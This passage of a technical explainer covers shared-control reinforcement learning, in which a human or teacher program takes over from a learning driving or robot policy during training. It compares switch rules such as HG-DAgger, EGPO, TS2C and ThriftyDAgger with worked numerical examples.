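# Shared control in reinforcement learning: training a policy under a supervisor who can take over

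## Reinforcement learning with a supervisor who can take control

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a task by acting, receiving a numerical score for what happens, and adjusting its behaviour to score more. In shared-control reinforcement learning, a supervisor watches the program during training and, when this seems necessary, replaces the program's chosen action with a different one. The supervisor may be a human at a steering wheel or another program that can already do the task. After training, the program acts without the supervisor. Researchers hope this arrangement will reduce accidents while the program is still incompetent and help it learn faster.

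Terms vary from paper to paper. The *learner* is the program being trained, also called the agent, student or novice. A *supervisor* is anyone or anything that can override the learner, and a *teacher* is a supervisor that is a trained program, usually one that no longer changes. A *takeover*, which many papers call an intervention, is one or more consecutive steps in which the supervisor's action replaces the learner's. The *switch rule* is the rule or judgement that determines whose action is carried out at each step.

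### A car learning to drive

In *HG-DAgger*, Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) trained a car to weave between stationary cars on a two-lane road. At each step the learner received seven numbers: the car's distance from the middle of the road, its orientation, its speed, the distances to the two edges of its lane, and the distances to the nearest obstacle in each lane. A description of the situation like this is called the *state*. The learner then output an *action*, here a steering angle and a speed. The mapping from states to actions is the *policy*, in recent work usually a neural network, and $\pi(a \mid s)$ denotes the probability that policy $\pi$ assigns to action $a$ in state $s$.

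That car learned purely by imitation. Reinforcement learning needs one more ingredient, the *reward*, a number that comes back from the environment after every action. Peng, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Driving via Expert Guided Policy Optimization*, rewarded a simulated car at each step for progress toward its destination and added 20 points on arrival. The learner's aim is to maximise the *return*, the sum of all future rewards with later ones counting for less:

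$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

The *discount factor* $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the 20 points for arriving are worth about 7.3 when the car still has 100 steps to go.

Most of the methods discussed below also train a *critic*, a second network that estimates $Q(s,a)$, the expected return after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following the policy. The critic can learn before the drive is over. Suppose the car earns a reward of 0.9 and the critic estimates a return of 40 from the next state. The estimate for the step just taken should then be 0.9 + 0.99 × 40 = 40.5, and training moves the critic's output toward that value. Training also shifts the policy toward actions with high estimates.

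The algorithm stores each step in a *replay buffer* as a record of state, action, reward and next state, and reuses old records many times. Many of them come from earlier, worse versions of the policy. Learning about one policy from data that another policy collected is called *off-policy learning*, and it allows a learner to learn from someone else's driving. The calculation that gave 40.5 is valid whoever was steering, as long as the estimate of 40 refers to the learner's own future behaviour. In practice, the critic is reliable only for actions similar to those in the buffer, which is a problem when a supervisor supplied many of them.

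### The trouble with trial and error, and with copying

A learner has to try an action to find out that it is good, so all reinforcement learning involves some experimenting. Learners often take the action with the highest estimated value most of the time and a random action otherwise. If the learner is driving a car, a random action may swerve it into traffic. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that a learner may have to experience dangerous situations before it can learn to avoid them, even with algorithms designed to make failures rarer.

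Reinforcement learning is also slow. *Teaching on a Budget* (Torrey and Taylor, 2013) used a toy problem called Mountain Car, in which a car with a weak engine must rock back and forth to get up a hill. The state consists of two numbers, and there are three possible actions. The learners needed about 100 attempts to reach their best performance, or about 300 when a finer grid described the state. At roughly 150 to 500 steps per attempt, even the quicker learners took tens of thousands of actions. A policy for driving a real car has far more to learn, and nobody can reset the car after a crash.

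The obvious alternative is to copy a competent driver. *Behaviour cloning* records the states an expert meets and the actions the expert takes, then trains a policy to predict the action from the state. The learner never experiments, so training is harmless. However, a good driver stays near the middle of the lane, so the recordings contain almost no examples of how to return there. When the policy drives, one small error puts the car in a state slightly unlike any in the training data, where another error is more likely, so errors can compound.

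Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate a bound on the damage that two of them had proved earlier. Let the copy choose wrongly with probability $\epsilon$ in the states that the expert visits, let each step cost between 0 and 1, and let the task last $H$ steps. If $J$ is the total expected cost, $\hat\pi$ the copy and $\pi^*$ the expert, then

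$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + H^2 \epsilon.$$

The bound grows with the square of $H$ because mistakes compound. The copy can make its first mistake at any of $H$ steps, with a probability of about $\epsilon$ at each, and may then go wrong on every remaining step, of which there are up to $H$. A controller that steers five times a second takes 300 steps a minute. With $\epsilon = 0.001$, we would expect 0.3 mistakes in that minute if mistakes didn't compound, but the bound permits 90. This is a worst case, but the bound is tight, because on some problems the number of mistakes does grow with the square of $H$.

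A better guarantee holds for a policy whose error rate is $\epsilon$ in the states that *it* visits. Its extra cost is at most $uH\epsilon$, where $u$ is the most that a single wrong action can add if the expert acts from the next step on. When an expert can repair any mistake within a few steps, $u$ stays small. With $u = 5$, the policy's cost on the one-minute drive is at most 1.5 higher than the expert's. So the learner needs training data that includes its own mistakes and the expert's recoveries from them.

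Ross and colleagues proposed *DAgger* (short for dataset aggregation), which trains a policy in rounds. In each round, the current policy acts and the expert labels every state it reaches with the correct action. The next policy trains on the labels from all rounds so far. Optionally, the expert's action replaces the learner's with some probability $\beta$, which shrinks over the rounds.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a kart-racing game whose track floats in space, with a human supplying the correct joystick position for each image. Behaviour cloning did not improve with more laps of expert driving, because the laps were nearly identical. DAgger produced a policy that never fell off after 15 rounds of one lap each. In a second test, on Super Mario Bros., the cloned player often got stuck against obstacles. The expert, a planning program, always jumped well before reaching an obstacle,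 so its recordings had no examples of getting away from one at close range. DAgger's player also got stuck in the early rounds, but it received the expert's labels for those situations and learned to get out. Letting the expert control Mario part of the time, at a rate that halved each round, raised the average distance slightly, from 2980 to 3030. Ross and colleagues suspect the gain came from the expert freeing Mario when he was stuck, which made the data more varied.

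However, DAgger lets a half-trained policy do much of the driving. Kelly and colleagues object to this for a real car, and they also doubt the quality of the labels when the expert is human. If $\beta$ is zero, the human turns a wheel that has no effect and gets no feedback. If $\beta$ is larger, control switches at random between the human and the policy, which feels like lag in the steering, and people change how they drive in response. Their remedy, human-gated DAgger (*HG-DAgger*), lets the human take control when the car enters a region that looks unsafe and keep it until the car is safe again. New labels come only from these recoveries.

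Kelly and colleagues tested the policies on a real vehicle among simulated obstacles. The HG-DAgger policy had no collisions and never left the road, DAgger's had one collision and one road departure, and the cloned policy had one collision and six departures. They warn that this is too little driving to support strong statistical conclusions. HG-DAgger discards the data from when the learner drives by itself, which a method with a reward and a replay buffer can use.

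### One step of training

Put a supervisor into the reinforcement-learning loop and a single step runs as follows.

1. Both parties receive the current state. A human supervisor usually sees more than the learner does: the whole road, say, where the learner gets seven numbers.
2. The learner's policy proposes an action. A teacher computes a proposal of its own at the same moment; a human may do nothing until alarmed.
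3. The switch rule picks one party.
4. The chosen action goes to the environment, which returns a reward and the next state.
5. The algorithm stores the transition in the replay buffer, typically with a mark that shows who was in control, and uses a batch of stored transitions to update the critic and the learner's policy.

What drives the car during training is therefore a combination of two policies. Xue, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Guarded Policy Optimization with Imperfect Online Demonstrations*, write this *mixed policy*, which most papers call the behaviour policy, in a form equivalent to

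$$\pi_{\text{mix}}(a \mid s) = T(s)\,\pi_{\text{sup}}(a \mid s) + \bigl(1 - T(s)\bigr)\,\pi_{\text{learner}}(a \mid s).$$

$T(s)$ is the switch rule. It equals 1 in states where the supervisor takes control and 0 elsewhere, so one of the two terms is always zero and the formula selects one action rather than averaging the two. The imitation methods can be written the same way. In HG-DAgger, $T(s)$ is 1 wherever the human judges the state unsafe. In DAgger, a coin toss with probability $\beta$ replaces $T(s)$ and does not depend on the state.

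Suppose a car travels at about 10 metres a second and chooses an action ten times a second. A lorry stands on the right side of the car's lane. Steering runs from −1 (full left) to +1 (full right), and the reward is the number of metres gained. The teacher takes over whenever its proposed steering differs from the policy's by more than 0.3.

| Step | Distance to lorry | Learner proposes | Teacher proposes | T(s) | Steering applied | Reward |
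|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.0 m | −0.05 | −0.10 | 0 | −0.05 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 11.0 m | +0.10 | −0.40 | 1 | −0.40 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 10.1 m | −0.30 | −0.35 | 0 | −0.30 | 1.0 |

At the first step the two proposals nearly agree, so the learner stays in control. At the second the learner wants to turn toward the lorry. The proposals differ by 0.5, so the supervisor takes over and steers sharply left. At the third step the learner again proposes an acceptable action and regains control. The *takeover rate*, the share of steps with the supervisor in control, is one third. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the discounted reward over the three steps is 1.0 + 0.99 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 1.0, or about 2.87.

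The score of 2.87 belongs to the mixed policy. The learner alone would have steered right at step 2 and been somewhere else at step 3, perhaps too close to miss the lorry. No collision took place, so there is no *training violation* (a safety failure during training), but the buffer also has no record of what the action +0.10 would have led to. The critic has to estimate that action's value from other data, and the policy learns from a drive it might not have completed alone. Papers call this gap between the training data and what the learner meets on its own *distributional shift*. It is extreme in behaviour cloning, where the expert is in control at every step.

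### Four ways of helping

Takeover is one of several things a supervisor could do about the +0.10 at step 2, and papers do not always keep them apart.

An adviser can suggest an action, such as steering left, but cannot take control, and the learner could in principle ignore the suggestion. Torrey and Taylor studied this kind of help. Their learning algorithms already allowed for random exploration, so the algorithms could treat an advised action as a particularly lucky exploratory one. Advice requires only that the adviser and learner share a set of actions, but a supervisor without control cannot guarantee safety.

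If the car is about to turn right toward a lorry, a blocker vetoes the turn. The learner finds out that turning right was unacceptable, but it gets no example of what a competent driver would have done. The veto may be enough information when there are only three possible actions, but it rules out very little when steering is continuous.

A takeover sends the −0.40 to the wheels and stores it in the buffer. It protects the learner as a veto would, and also provides a short demonstration that starts from a bad situation the learner created. Cloning lacks such demonstrations, by the argument about $u$ above. Peng and colleagues make the same point about their guardian, which continues from the risky state and shows how to get out of it.

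Blending takes a weighted average of the two commands. Equal weights on +0.10 and −0.40 give −0.15, a gentle left turn that neither party proposed and that may be too weak to clear the lorry. Averaging is risky when there are two good ways round an obstacle and the path between them leads straight into it. When the two commands are close, blending avoids sudden jumps in control.

Blending is more common in an older field, also called "shared control", in which a machine assists a human operator. A powered wheelchair, for example, may combine its user's commands with its own. That help is meant to last, whereas in training with takeovers the help goes to the learner and is meant to become unnecessary. The older field also has a lesson for human supervisors. Kelly and colleagues point to aviation, where pilots who notice that an automatic system has reduced their authority tend to overcorrect,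 and then pilot and system work against each other. This was one of their reasons for giving the human long, uninterrupted stretches of control.

### From advice to takeover

Torrey and Taylor limited their teacher to a fixed number of pieces of advice and studied when it should give them. In one of their methods, the teacher advised only in states where its own estimates showed a large gap between the best and worst actions, $I(s) = \max_a Q(s,a) - \min_a Q(s,a)$. They found that the same amount of advice could have different effects depending on its timing. *Teacher-Student Framework* (Zimmer, Viappiani and Weng, 2014) made the teacher a reinforcement learner too, so that it learned when to advise. On Mountain Car, this teacher did better than Torrey and Taylor's hand-written rules.

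Safety became the main motive a few years later. In *Trial without Error* (2017), Saunders, Sastry and colleagues had a human block catastrophic actions by a program learning Atari games, then trained a second program to imitate the human's decisions. Soon afterwards, Hilleli and El-Yaniv automated both the decision to take over and the driving. According to the summary in *Efficiently Combining Human Demonstrations and Interventions for Safe Training of Autonomous Systems* (2018), a classifier trained with human help detected unsafe states, a policy trained on human demonstrations then took over, and that policy's actions went into the learner's replay buffer. This system already contained most of the later design. HG-DAgger, also from 2018, used pure imitation learning and had a human decide both when to take over and how to steer.

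Three methods from an overlapping group of researchers then gave the approach its present form for driving. Peng and colleagues introduced EGPO, which combines takeovers by a strong teacher with off-policy learning and limits how often the learner may cause them. *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization* (Li, Peng and Zhou, 2022) introduced HACO, which puts a human in the teacher's place. Xue and colleagues introduced Teacher-Student Shared Control (TS2C), which drops the requirement that the teacher be good at the task.

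Robotics researchers are again trying to reduce the human supervisor's workload. *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes an intervention agent that learns alongside the policy and decides when to step in, which correction to make and when to hand control back. A human remains on call in case the agent fails.

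## When the supervisor takes over

The car crashes if a switch rule leaves the learner in control for too long, and the replay buffer fills with the supervisor's driving if the rule takes over too readily. The rules in use differ mainly in the information they need: a human's opinion, the teacher's action probabilities, the teacher's estimates of future reward, or a measure of how familiar the situation is.

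### Human judgement

HG-DAgger lets the driver decide when to take over. Kelly and colleagues write $P$ for the set of states that the driver considers safe, so $T(s) = 1$ whenever $s \notin P$. Much of the method's appeal is that nobody has to write $P$ down, so the driver can react to anything visible on the road without explaining what looked wrong. In the real car, the driver took control by turning the steering wheel and gave it back by pressing a button. The formula doesn't account for the button press. After a takeover, the car may already be back in $P$ while the driver is still steering, so control depends on recent history as well as the current state. *Q-OIL* (2026) includes history in its model of the human. After collecting real takeovers, it proposes that people decide by how the task has been progressing, so they might step in after a long struggle but tolerate the same state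 after a smooth approach.

Humans need time to notice and react. If that takes a second, the car in the lorry example has covered 10 of its 12 metres. Kelly and colleagues advise against HG-DAgger wherever the expert cannot quickly recognise an unsafe situation and respond to it. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021) add in *ThriftyDAgger* that somebody has to watch the whole time, which becomes impractical when a few people supervise many robots. They also doubt that people can reliably tell when a robot needs help and when to hand back control.

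### Fixed limits

A computer reacts faster than a human, and the simplest way to have it decide when to take over is to give it written rules for recognizing danger. In one version of EGPO, Peng and colleagues had the teacher take over whenever the car came too close to another vehicle or to the edge of the road. Learners trained this way completed 57% of their test drives, compared with 85% under EGPO's usual rule.

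Peng and colleagues explain that it is hard to list rules for every dangerous situation. Distance alone is also ambiguous, since two metres from a parked car is fine at walking pace but alarming at 10 metres a second. But they tested only one such rule, and one that included speed might have done better.

Fixed limits are still used on real robots, where a task may have fewer ways to go wrong than driving on a busy road. *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same two distance thresholds, 5 mm and 2 cm, for all its tasks. When the starting position is always the same, it also stops takeovers permanently after the first successful attempt with fewer than 10 of them, because the recorded demonstration they are based on may not be the best way to do the task.

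### Action likelihood

EGPO's usual rule needs no list of dangers, only a teacher that assigns probabilities to actions. The learner keeps control if its proposal lies in the set

$$A_\eta(s) = \{a : \pi_{\text{sup}}(a \mid s) \ge \eta\},$$

which contains every action that the teacher would itself choose with probability at least $\eta$. Otherwise, the environment receives an action drawn from the teacher's policy. At $\eta = 0$ the teacher never takes over, and the method reduces to ordinary reinforcement learning. Above 0.05, Peng and colleagues found that performance fell as $\eta$ rose, which they attribute to the learner's shrinking freedom to explore.

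This test looks at the proposed action as well as the state, so the learner can keep control on one visit to a state and lose it on the next. Let $F(s)$ be the probability that the learner proposes something outside the set. The mixed policy is then

$$\pi_{\text{mix}}(a \mid s) = \pi_{\text{learner}}(a \mid s)\,\mathbf{1}[a \in A_\eta(s)] + \pi_{\text{sup}}(a \mid s)\,F(s),$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if not. Suppose the learner steers gently 70% of the time and turns sharply 30% of the time, and sharp turns fall outside the set. Then $F(s)$ is 0.3, and the teacher's actions replace every sharp turn.

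For a continuous action such as steering, the "probability" is a density, which makes the rule sensitive to how random the teacher is. Suppose the teacher's steering follows a bell curve centred on straight ahead, with a standard deviation of 0.1. At $\eta = 0.05$, the rule accepts anything within about 0.30 of the centre, the same tolerance as in the lorry example. With the same centre, the tolerance shrinks to 0.16 if the standard deviation is 0.05 and grows to 0.54 if it is 0.2.

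Xue and colleagues ran into this when EGPO performed very poorly with a teacher they had trained with soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard off-policy algorithm. They explain that this teacher's actions varied less than those of their usual teachers, so fewer of the learner's actions passed the test and the takeover rate was high.

EGPO's takeover rate falls as the learner improves, but it seems high even with a suitable teacher. Xue and colleagues found that EGPO's rate stayed high while TS2C's dropped quickly. *Safety-Regulated Transfer Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Teacher Guidance* (2026) also reports more frequent takeovers under EGPO than under its own adaptive rule.

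A strict rule does little harm when the teacher is nearly right. Xue and colleagues also compared methods on three simulated control tasks outside driving. EGPO did best on Pendulum, which has a one-dimensional action, and struggled on Hopper and Walker, which are more complex. They say the best action on Pendulum is close to the teacher's, so small adjustments are enough, while on the other two tasks it is much further away.

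### Expected return, and a slow car ahead

Xue and colleagues illustrate the problem with a car stuck behind a slower one. The learner is about to overtake, while the teacher would stay behind. A rule that compares their actions gives the teacher control, so the car keeps following and the learner can never complete an overtake.

TS2C compares expected returns instead. Let $Q^{\text{sup}}(s,a)$ be the expected return if the car takes action $a$ now and the teacher drives from the next step on. Let $V^{\text{sup}}(s)$ be the expected return if the teacher drives from now on. The rule is

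$$T(s) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } V^{\text{sup}}(s) - \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_{\text{learner}}(\cdot \mid s)}\bigl[Q^{\text{sup}}(s,a)\bigr] > \varepsilon, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average over the actions the learner might propose. The learner can differ from the teacher as long as the expected loss is at most $\varepsilon$.

Here is the overtaking case with invented returns. The reward is again metres gained, $\gamma$ is 0.99, and the teacher's steering has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.1. If the teacher drives from now on, the expected return is 40.0. For simplicity, we assume the learner always proposes the same action in a given state, so we don't need to average over its proposals.

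Pulling out to the left gains 0.9 metres. The car is then partly in the left lane, and the teacher would drop back behind the slow car and collect a further 38.9, so the estimate for pulling out is 0.9 + 0.99 × 38.9 = 39.4. Swerving right, toward the edge of the road, also gains 0.9 metres. But from there the teacher can save the car only about half the time, so the expected return is only 20 and the estimate is 0.9 + 0.99 × 20 = 20.7.

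| Learner's proposal | Steering | Teacher's density | In control, likelihood rule (η = 0.05) | Expected loss | In control, value rule (ε = 1.2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep following | +0.02 | 3.9 | learner | 0.0 | learner |
| Pull out to pass | −0.35 | 0.009 | teacher | 0.6 | learner |
| Swerve off the road | +0.80 | below 0.001 | teacher | 19.3 | teacher |

The likelihood rule stops both the swerve and the overtake because the teacher would rarely do either, while the value rule stops only the swerve. Xue and colleagues show the same contrast in screenshots from MetaDrive, a driving simulator that Peng and colleagues also use. The car stays behind a slower vehicle under an action-based rule but turns left and overtakes it under the value rule.

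They also tested TS2C with an action-based rule in place of the value rule, and it performed badly. The action-based rule in their analysis is not quite EGPO's. It triggers a takeover when

$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_{\text{sup}}(\cdot \mid s)}\bigl[\log \pi_{\text{learner}}(a \mid s)\bigr] < \varepsilon,$$

that is, when the learner gives too little probability to the teacher's actions. EGPO scores the learner's action under the teacher's policy, which is the other way round. Either way, a learner that reliably pulls out where the teacher would follow loses control.

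The value rule can also miss rare dangerous actions, because its formula averages over everything the learner might do in a state. This differs from the description on Xue and colleagues' project page, where the teacher intervenes only when the learner's action is dangerous or has a low expected return. Suppose the learner keeps following 95% of the time and swerves off the road 5% of the time. The average estimate is 0.95 × 40.0 + 0.05 × 20.7 = 39.0, so the expected loss is about 1.0. This is below the threshold, so the formula, taken literally, leaves the learner in control even when it swerves. A program could avoid this by scoring the action the learner has actually drawn.

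The rule also depends on a reward that reflects danger. MetaDrive counts collisions as a separate cost rather than in the reward, so a collision that doesn't slow the car much may look harmless. For safety-critical tasks, Xue and colleagues define a version that subtracts a multiple of the cost from the reward before computing $V^{\text{sup}}$ and $Q^{\text{sup}}$. Neither value can be computed without a reward signal, which they list as a limitation of the method.

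### One deviation at a time

In the table, pulling out is worth less than following, even though passing a slow car should bring a higher return, because $Q^{\text{sup}}$ assumes that the learner acts for one step and the teacher then takes over and abandons the overtake. If completing the overtake would return 46, the six points it gains over following would not enter the calculation. The rule permits the pass only because a false start loses little return, and it applies the same test at every later step.

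The value rule therefore allows a plan if the teacher could abandon it at every stage with little loss of expected return, and some good plans don't meet this condition. The learner might speed up behind the slow car to pass it quickly, planning to be in the left lane by the time it gets close. If the teacher had to continue from that speed and position, it would brake hard and sometimes hit the car in front. If this lowers the expected return after the step to 36, and the car gains 1.1 metres during the step, the estimate is 1.1 + 0.99 × 36 = 36.7. The expected loss is 3.3, and the teacher takes over. This is a false alarm, because the plan was good, but it is a sensible precaution if nobody can be sure that the learner will pull out in time.

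The opposite error is missing small losses that accumulate. Suppose the car is stopped on an empty road, the learner proposes to stay there, and the teacher could earn 40 by driving off. Waiting for one step earns nothing and leaves the state unchanged, so its estimated value is 0 + 0.99 × 40 = 39.6. The loss is 0.4, well under the threshold. The same is true at the next step, so the learner could wait indefinitely without causing a takeover. Xue and colleagues derive a bound on the total of such losses, but the learner still has to learn from its own reward signal to get the car moving.

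### Training the teacher's critic

A trained driving policy may not come with a reliable estimate of $Q^{\text{sup}}$. TS2C trains one before the learner starts, in a warm-up phase where the teacher drives for 50,000 steps with random noise added to its actions. Peng and colleagues equate 200,000 steps in the same simulator with about 11 hours of driving, so the warm-up amounts to roughly two and three-quarter hours of driving.

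Ten critic networks with the same structure but different starting weights learn from these recordings. Their training target is the reward plus $\gamma$ times the average of their ten estimates for the next state and the teacher's next action. This is the same kind of calculation that gave 40.5 in the introduction.

The noise is there because without it the teacher would stay in a narrow range of states and never pull out from behind a slow car. The listed variance is 0.5, a standard deviation of about 0.7, which is large if steering runs from −1 to +1. But the noise changes at every step, and an overtake needs many consistent actions in a row, so the recordings probably contain many brief wobbles toward the left lane and few stretches alongside a slower car.

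Xue and colleagues also add the noise to the teacher's next action when they compute the target, so the critics estimate the returns of a teacher that keeps driving with noise. Such a teacher would hit the neighbouring car more often than one without noise, which could make passing look more dangerous than it is.

Because the critics may be wrong about unfamiliar states, TS2C has a second trigger. If $Q_i$ is the estimate from network $i$, the teacher takes over when either of these conditions holds:

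$$\text{Mean}_i\Bigl[\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_{\text{sup}}} Q_i(s,a) - \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_{\text{learner}}} Q_i(s,a)\Bigr] > \varepsilon_1$$

$$\text{Var}_i\Bigl[\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_{\text{learner}}} Q_i(s,a)\Bigr] > \varepsilon_2$$

The first test is the value rule with the average of the ten networks in place of the true values. The second measures the variance of the networks' estimates for the learner's action. Suppose five networks estimate the value of pulling out at 37.4 and the other five at 41.4. The average is still 39.4 and the expected loss 0.6, but the variance is 4. Xue and colleagues set $\varepsilon_1 = 1.2$ for the loss and $\varepsilon_2 = 2.5$ for the variance, so the teacher takes over because the variance is too high. They chose these thresholds to keep the average takeover rate below 5%, so anyone using a different task or reward scale would have to retune them.

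Disagreement is only a partial safeguard because all ten networks learn from the same recordings and can share a mistake. If they all rate a dangerous action as harmless, neither condition holds and the teacher doesn't intervene. The teacher also blocks a harmless action if they all rate it as dangerous. Xue and colleagues found that using an ensemble was important for performance but that changing the variance threshold had little effect. The ensemble may therefore help more by averaging out errors than by triggering takeovers when the networks disagree.

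Mistakes also persist, because the published algorithm trains the teacher's critics only during the warm-up. If the learner later completes a hundred safe overtakes, those drives train only the learner's own critic. A false alarm in a particular state will therefore recur for as long as the learner proposes the same action there. Continuing to train the teacher's critics might help, but the new data would have to be used with care, because $Q^{\text{sup}}$ describes a future in which the teacher drives.

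### Novelty and risk

Disagreement between networks can also be the main trigger. EnsembleDAgger represents the learner as several policy networks and lets it act only when their outputs are similar, but its inventors gave no procedure for choosing the threshold. Kelly and colleagues, who build on this method, derived a threshold from human takeovers. They recorded the disagreement, which they call *doubt*, at each takeover and averaged the last quarter of the records, because later records come from policies that more closely resemble the final one.

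Kelly and colleagues checked whether this threshold separates safe states from dangerous ones, though they did not use it to switch control. In simulation, they started the finished policy from similar positions on either side of the threshold. On the high-doubt side, the policy had 12 times as many collisions per metre and left the road 20 times as often. So doubt does indicate danger, at least on this simple road. However, raising the threshold by a fairly small factor caused dangerous areas to be classed as safe. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (2025) argues that uncertainty rules adapt poorly as the learner changes, and trains a network to predict human takeovers instead.

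Hoque and colleagues raise a different objection: a state can be familiar and still difficult. A robot may have seen many examples of a narrow gap and still lack the precision to get through it. ThriftyDAgger therefore combines two tests and calls for a human when either gives a high value. *Novelty* is the variance between the outputs of several copies of the learner's policy. *Risk* is

$$\text{Risk}(s) = 1 - Q_G\bigl(s, \pi_{\text{learner}}(s)\bigr),$$

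where $Q_G$ is a critic's estimate of the discounted probability that the robot will reach its goal.

Unlike TS2C's critics, $Q_G$ estimates what happens if the learner itself carries on, so it could in principle give a high value to speeding up before an overtake when that is part of a plan that works. But the learner keeps changing, so Hoque and colleagues retrain the critic after every episode. Discounting also lowers $Q_G$ when success is many steps away. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a robot that is certain to succeed in 100 steps has a $Q_G$ of only 0.37, and so a risk of 0.63. Hoque and colleagues point out that the critic only needs to separate risky states from the rest, so its exact values matter less than they would for training a policy.

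They set the takeover thresholds by how often a person is willing to be called. If that is 1% of steps, each threshold is the 99th percentile of the values in the states the robot has visited so far. The 1% applies to each test separately, so the total can be higher. In their simulation, novelty triggered switches on 1.15% of steps and risk on 0.79%.

Returning control to the robot has separate, stricter conditions. The human's and robot's actions must be close, and the risk must be below its median over the visited states. In the lorry example, the teacher was in control for only one step because the program applied the same test each time. Such brief takeovers are exhausting for a human teacher, though harmless for a computer. The gap between the two risk thresholds prevents control from switching rapidly back and forth.

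The simulated task was to pick up a ring and thread it over a cylinder. After training, the ThriftyDAgger robot succeeded without help in 73 of 100 attempts. Versions trained without the novelty test or without the risk test each succeeded in 49, so both tests seem to contribute. HG-DAgger, in which the human chose when to take over, succeeded in 57. ThriftyDAgger had some advantage in this comparison, since it used 43.6 human actions per successful training episode and HG-DAgger used only 20.3. But the version without the novelty test used 35.1 and still did worse than HG-DAgger, so more human data alone did not guarantee success.

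SafeDAgger, an earlier method, calls for help when it predicts a large difference between the robot's action and the human's. It succeeded in 24 attempts, no more than behaviour cloning. Hoque and colleagues argue that such differences often matter little while a gripper moves through empty space but matter a great deal when it closes on an object. Xue and colleagues make a similar complaint about the slow car.

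### Help on a budget

Torrey and Taylor had already tried to measure how much the choice of action matters in a state $s$. Their score, $I(s)$, is the gap between the teacher's highest and lowest estimates of an action's value in that state. In *importance advising*, the teacher gives advice if it has budget left and $I(s)$ is at least a threshold $t$. Behind the slow car, the best action might be worth 40 and hitting the car might be worth 5, so the importance is 35. On an empty road, where the teacher could recover from almost any action, the importance might be 2. A teacher with a small advice budget should save it for situations like the slow car.

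The score doesn't depend on what the learner is about to do, so a learner that is already going to follow at a safe distance uses up as much advice as one that is about to crash. *Mistake correcting* has the learner announce its action first, and adds the condition that the teacher advises only if it would choose a different one. When announcements are impractical, *predictive advising* trains a classifier to guess the learner's action from its past behaviour.

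Torrey and Taylor compared these methods on the game Pac-Man with a budget of 1,000 pieces of advice, about half the number of moves in one good game. The baseline gave all its advice at the start. Importance advising was slightly better than the baseline, and mistake correcting was consistently better than importance advising. Predictive advising did nearly as well as mistake correcting when the classifier was accurate enough. On Mountain Car, where the classifier was right only about half the time, predictive advising lost its advantage over importance advising.

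Importance advising's small lead over the baseline calls for some caution, because Torrey and Taylor tried ten values of $t$ for each pair of teacher and learner and reported the best, while the baseline had nothing to tune. Mistake correcting's lead over importance advising is more convincing, because both methods had a threshold to tune.

In shared control, the learner's proposed action reaches the switch before it reaches the wheels, so mistake correcting requires no extra communication. The value rule also estimates how harmful the particular mistake would be.

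Xue and colleagues compared TS2C with importance advising, but they had to adapt importance advising to continuous steering, where nobody can list every action. They drew ten actions from the teacher's own policy and triggered a takeover when the difference between the highest and lowest estimates exceeded 2.8. The score therefore measures the spread among actions the teacher is likely to take, rather than among all possible actions. A consistent teacher will propose ten nearly identical safe actions even at the edge of a cliff, so the difference is small where a mistake would be fatal. TS2C outperformed this version, but that is little evidence about how it compares with the original method.

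A fixed budget is also unsuitable for safety. Torrey and Taylor's teacher stops advising once its budget is used up, even if the learner's next move loses the game. That is acceptable in Pac-Man, but a supervisor who has to prevent collisions cannot stop after a fixed number of takeovers. EGPO and TS2C don't limit the number of takeovers and instead penalise the learner for needing help.

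## What the learner does with takeover data

Suppose a human supervises a car approaching a stationary lorry at 10 metres a second. The action is now a pedal position, from −1 (full brake) to +1 (full throttle), and the reward is again the number of metres gained. The learner holds the pedal at +0.2, which keeps the speed constant. With 8 metres left, the human brakes fully and the car stops just short of the lorry.

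| Distance to lorry | Learner proposes | Human applies | Action executed | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | +0.2 | nothing | +0.2 | 1.0 |
| 9 m | +0.2 | nothing | +0.2 | 1.0 |
| 8 m | +0.2 | −1.0 | −1.0 | 0.96 |

### The action nobody tried

An ordinary replay buffer stores one action per step, but the last row has two actions, and only the executed one caused the reward and the next state. Suppose the critic estimates a return of 30 from that next state, since the car can stop and then drive round the lorry. The target for braking is 0.96 + 0.99 × 30, or about 30.7. If the buffer stored the same outcome under the proposed action, the critic would learn a value of about 30.7 for driving on with 8 metres left, and training would make the policy more likely to drive on.

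Peng, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation*, explain why rewarding the human's action with +1 and the rejected action with −1 doesn't work. The critic's target depends on the next state, and nobody knows which state would have followed the rejected action. Trying that action to find out could cause the accident the human took over to prevent. That leaves only the +1, which the learner receives whenever the human is in control. In a preliminary experiment, the learner behaved badly all the time, which kept the human in control, and it never learned the task.

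The methods below differ mainly in how they treat the rejected action.

### Copying the supervisor

HG-DAgger ignores the rejected action and trains the policy to predict the supervisor's. If $D_h$ is the set of states and human actions from takeovers, together with any initial demonstrations, the loss is

$$L(\pi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a_h)\sim D_h}\bigl[\log \pi(a_h \mid s)\bigr].$$

Reducing this loss raises the probability of full braking at 8 metres. The steps at 10 and 9 metres are not in $D_h$, so the loss does not train the learner to approach the lorry more slowly. A learner that copied the supervisor's takeovers perfectly would still drive fast towards every lorry and stop at the last moment. Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023) make the same point in *RLIF* about a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision, arguing that the learner would do better to stay out of such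 situations.

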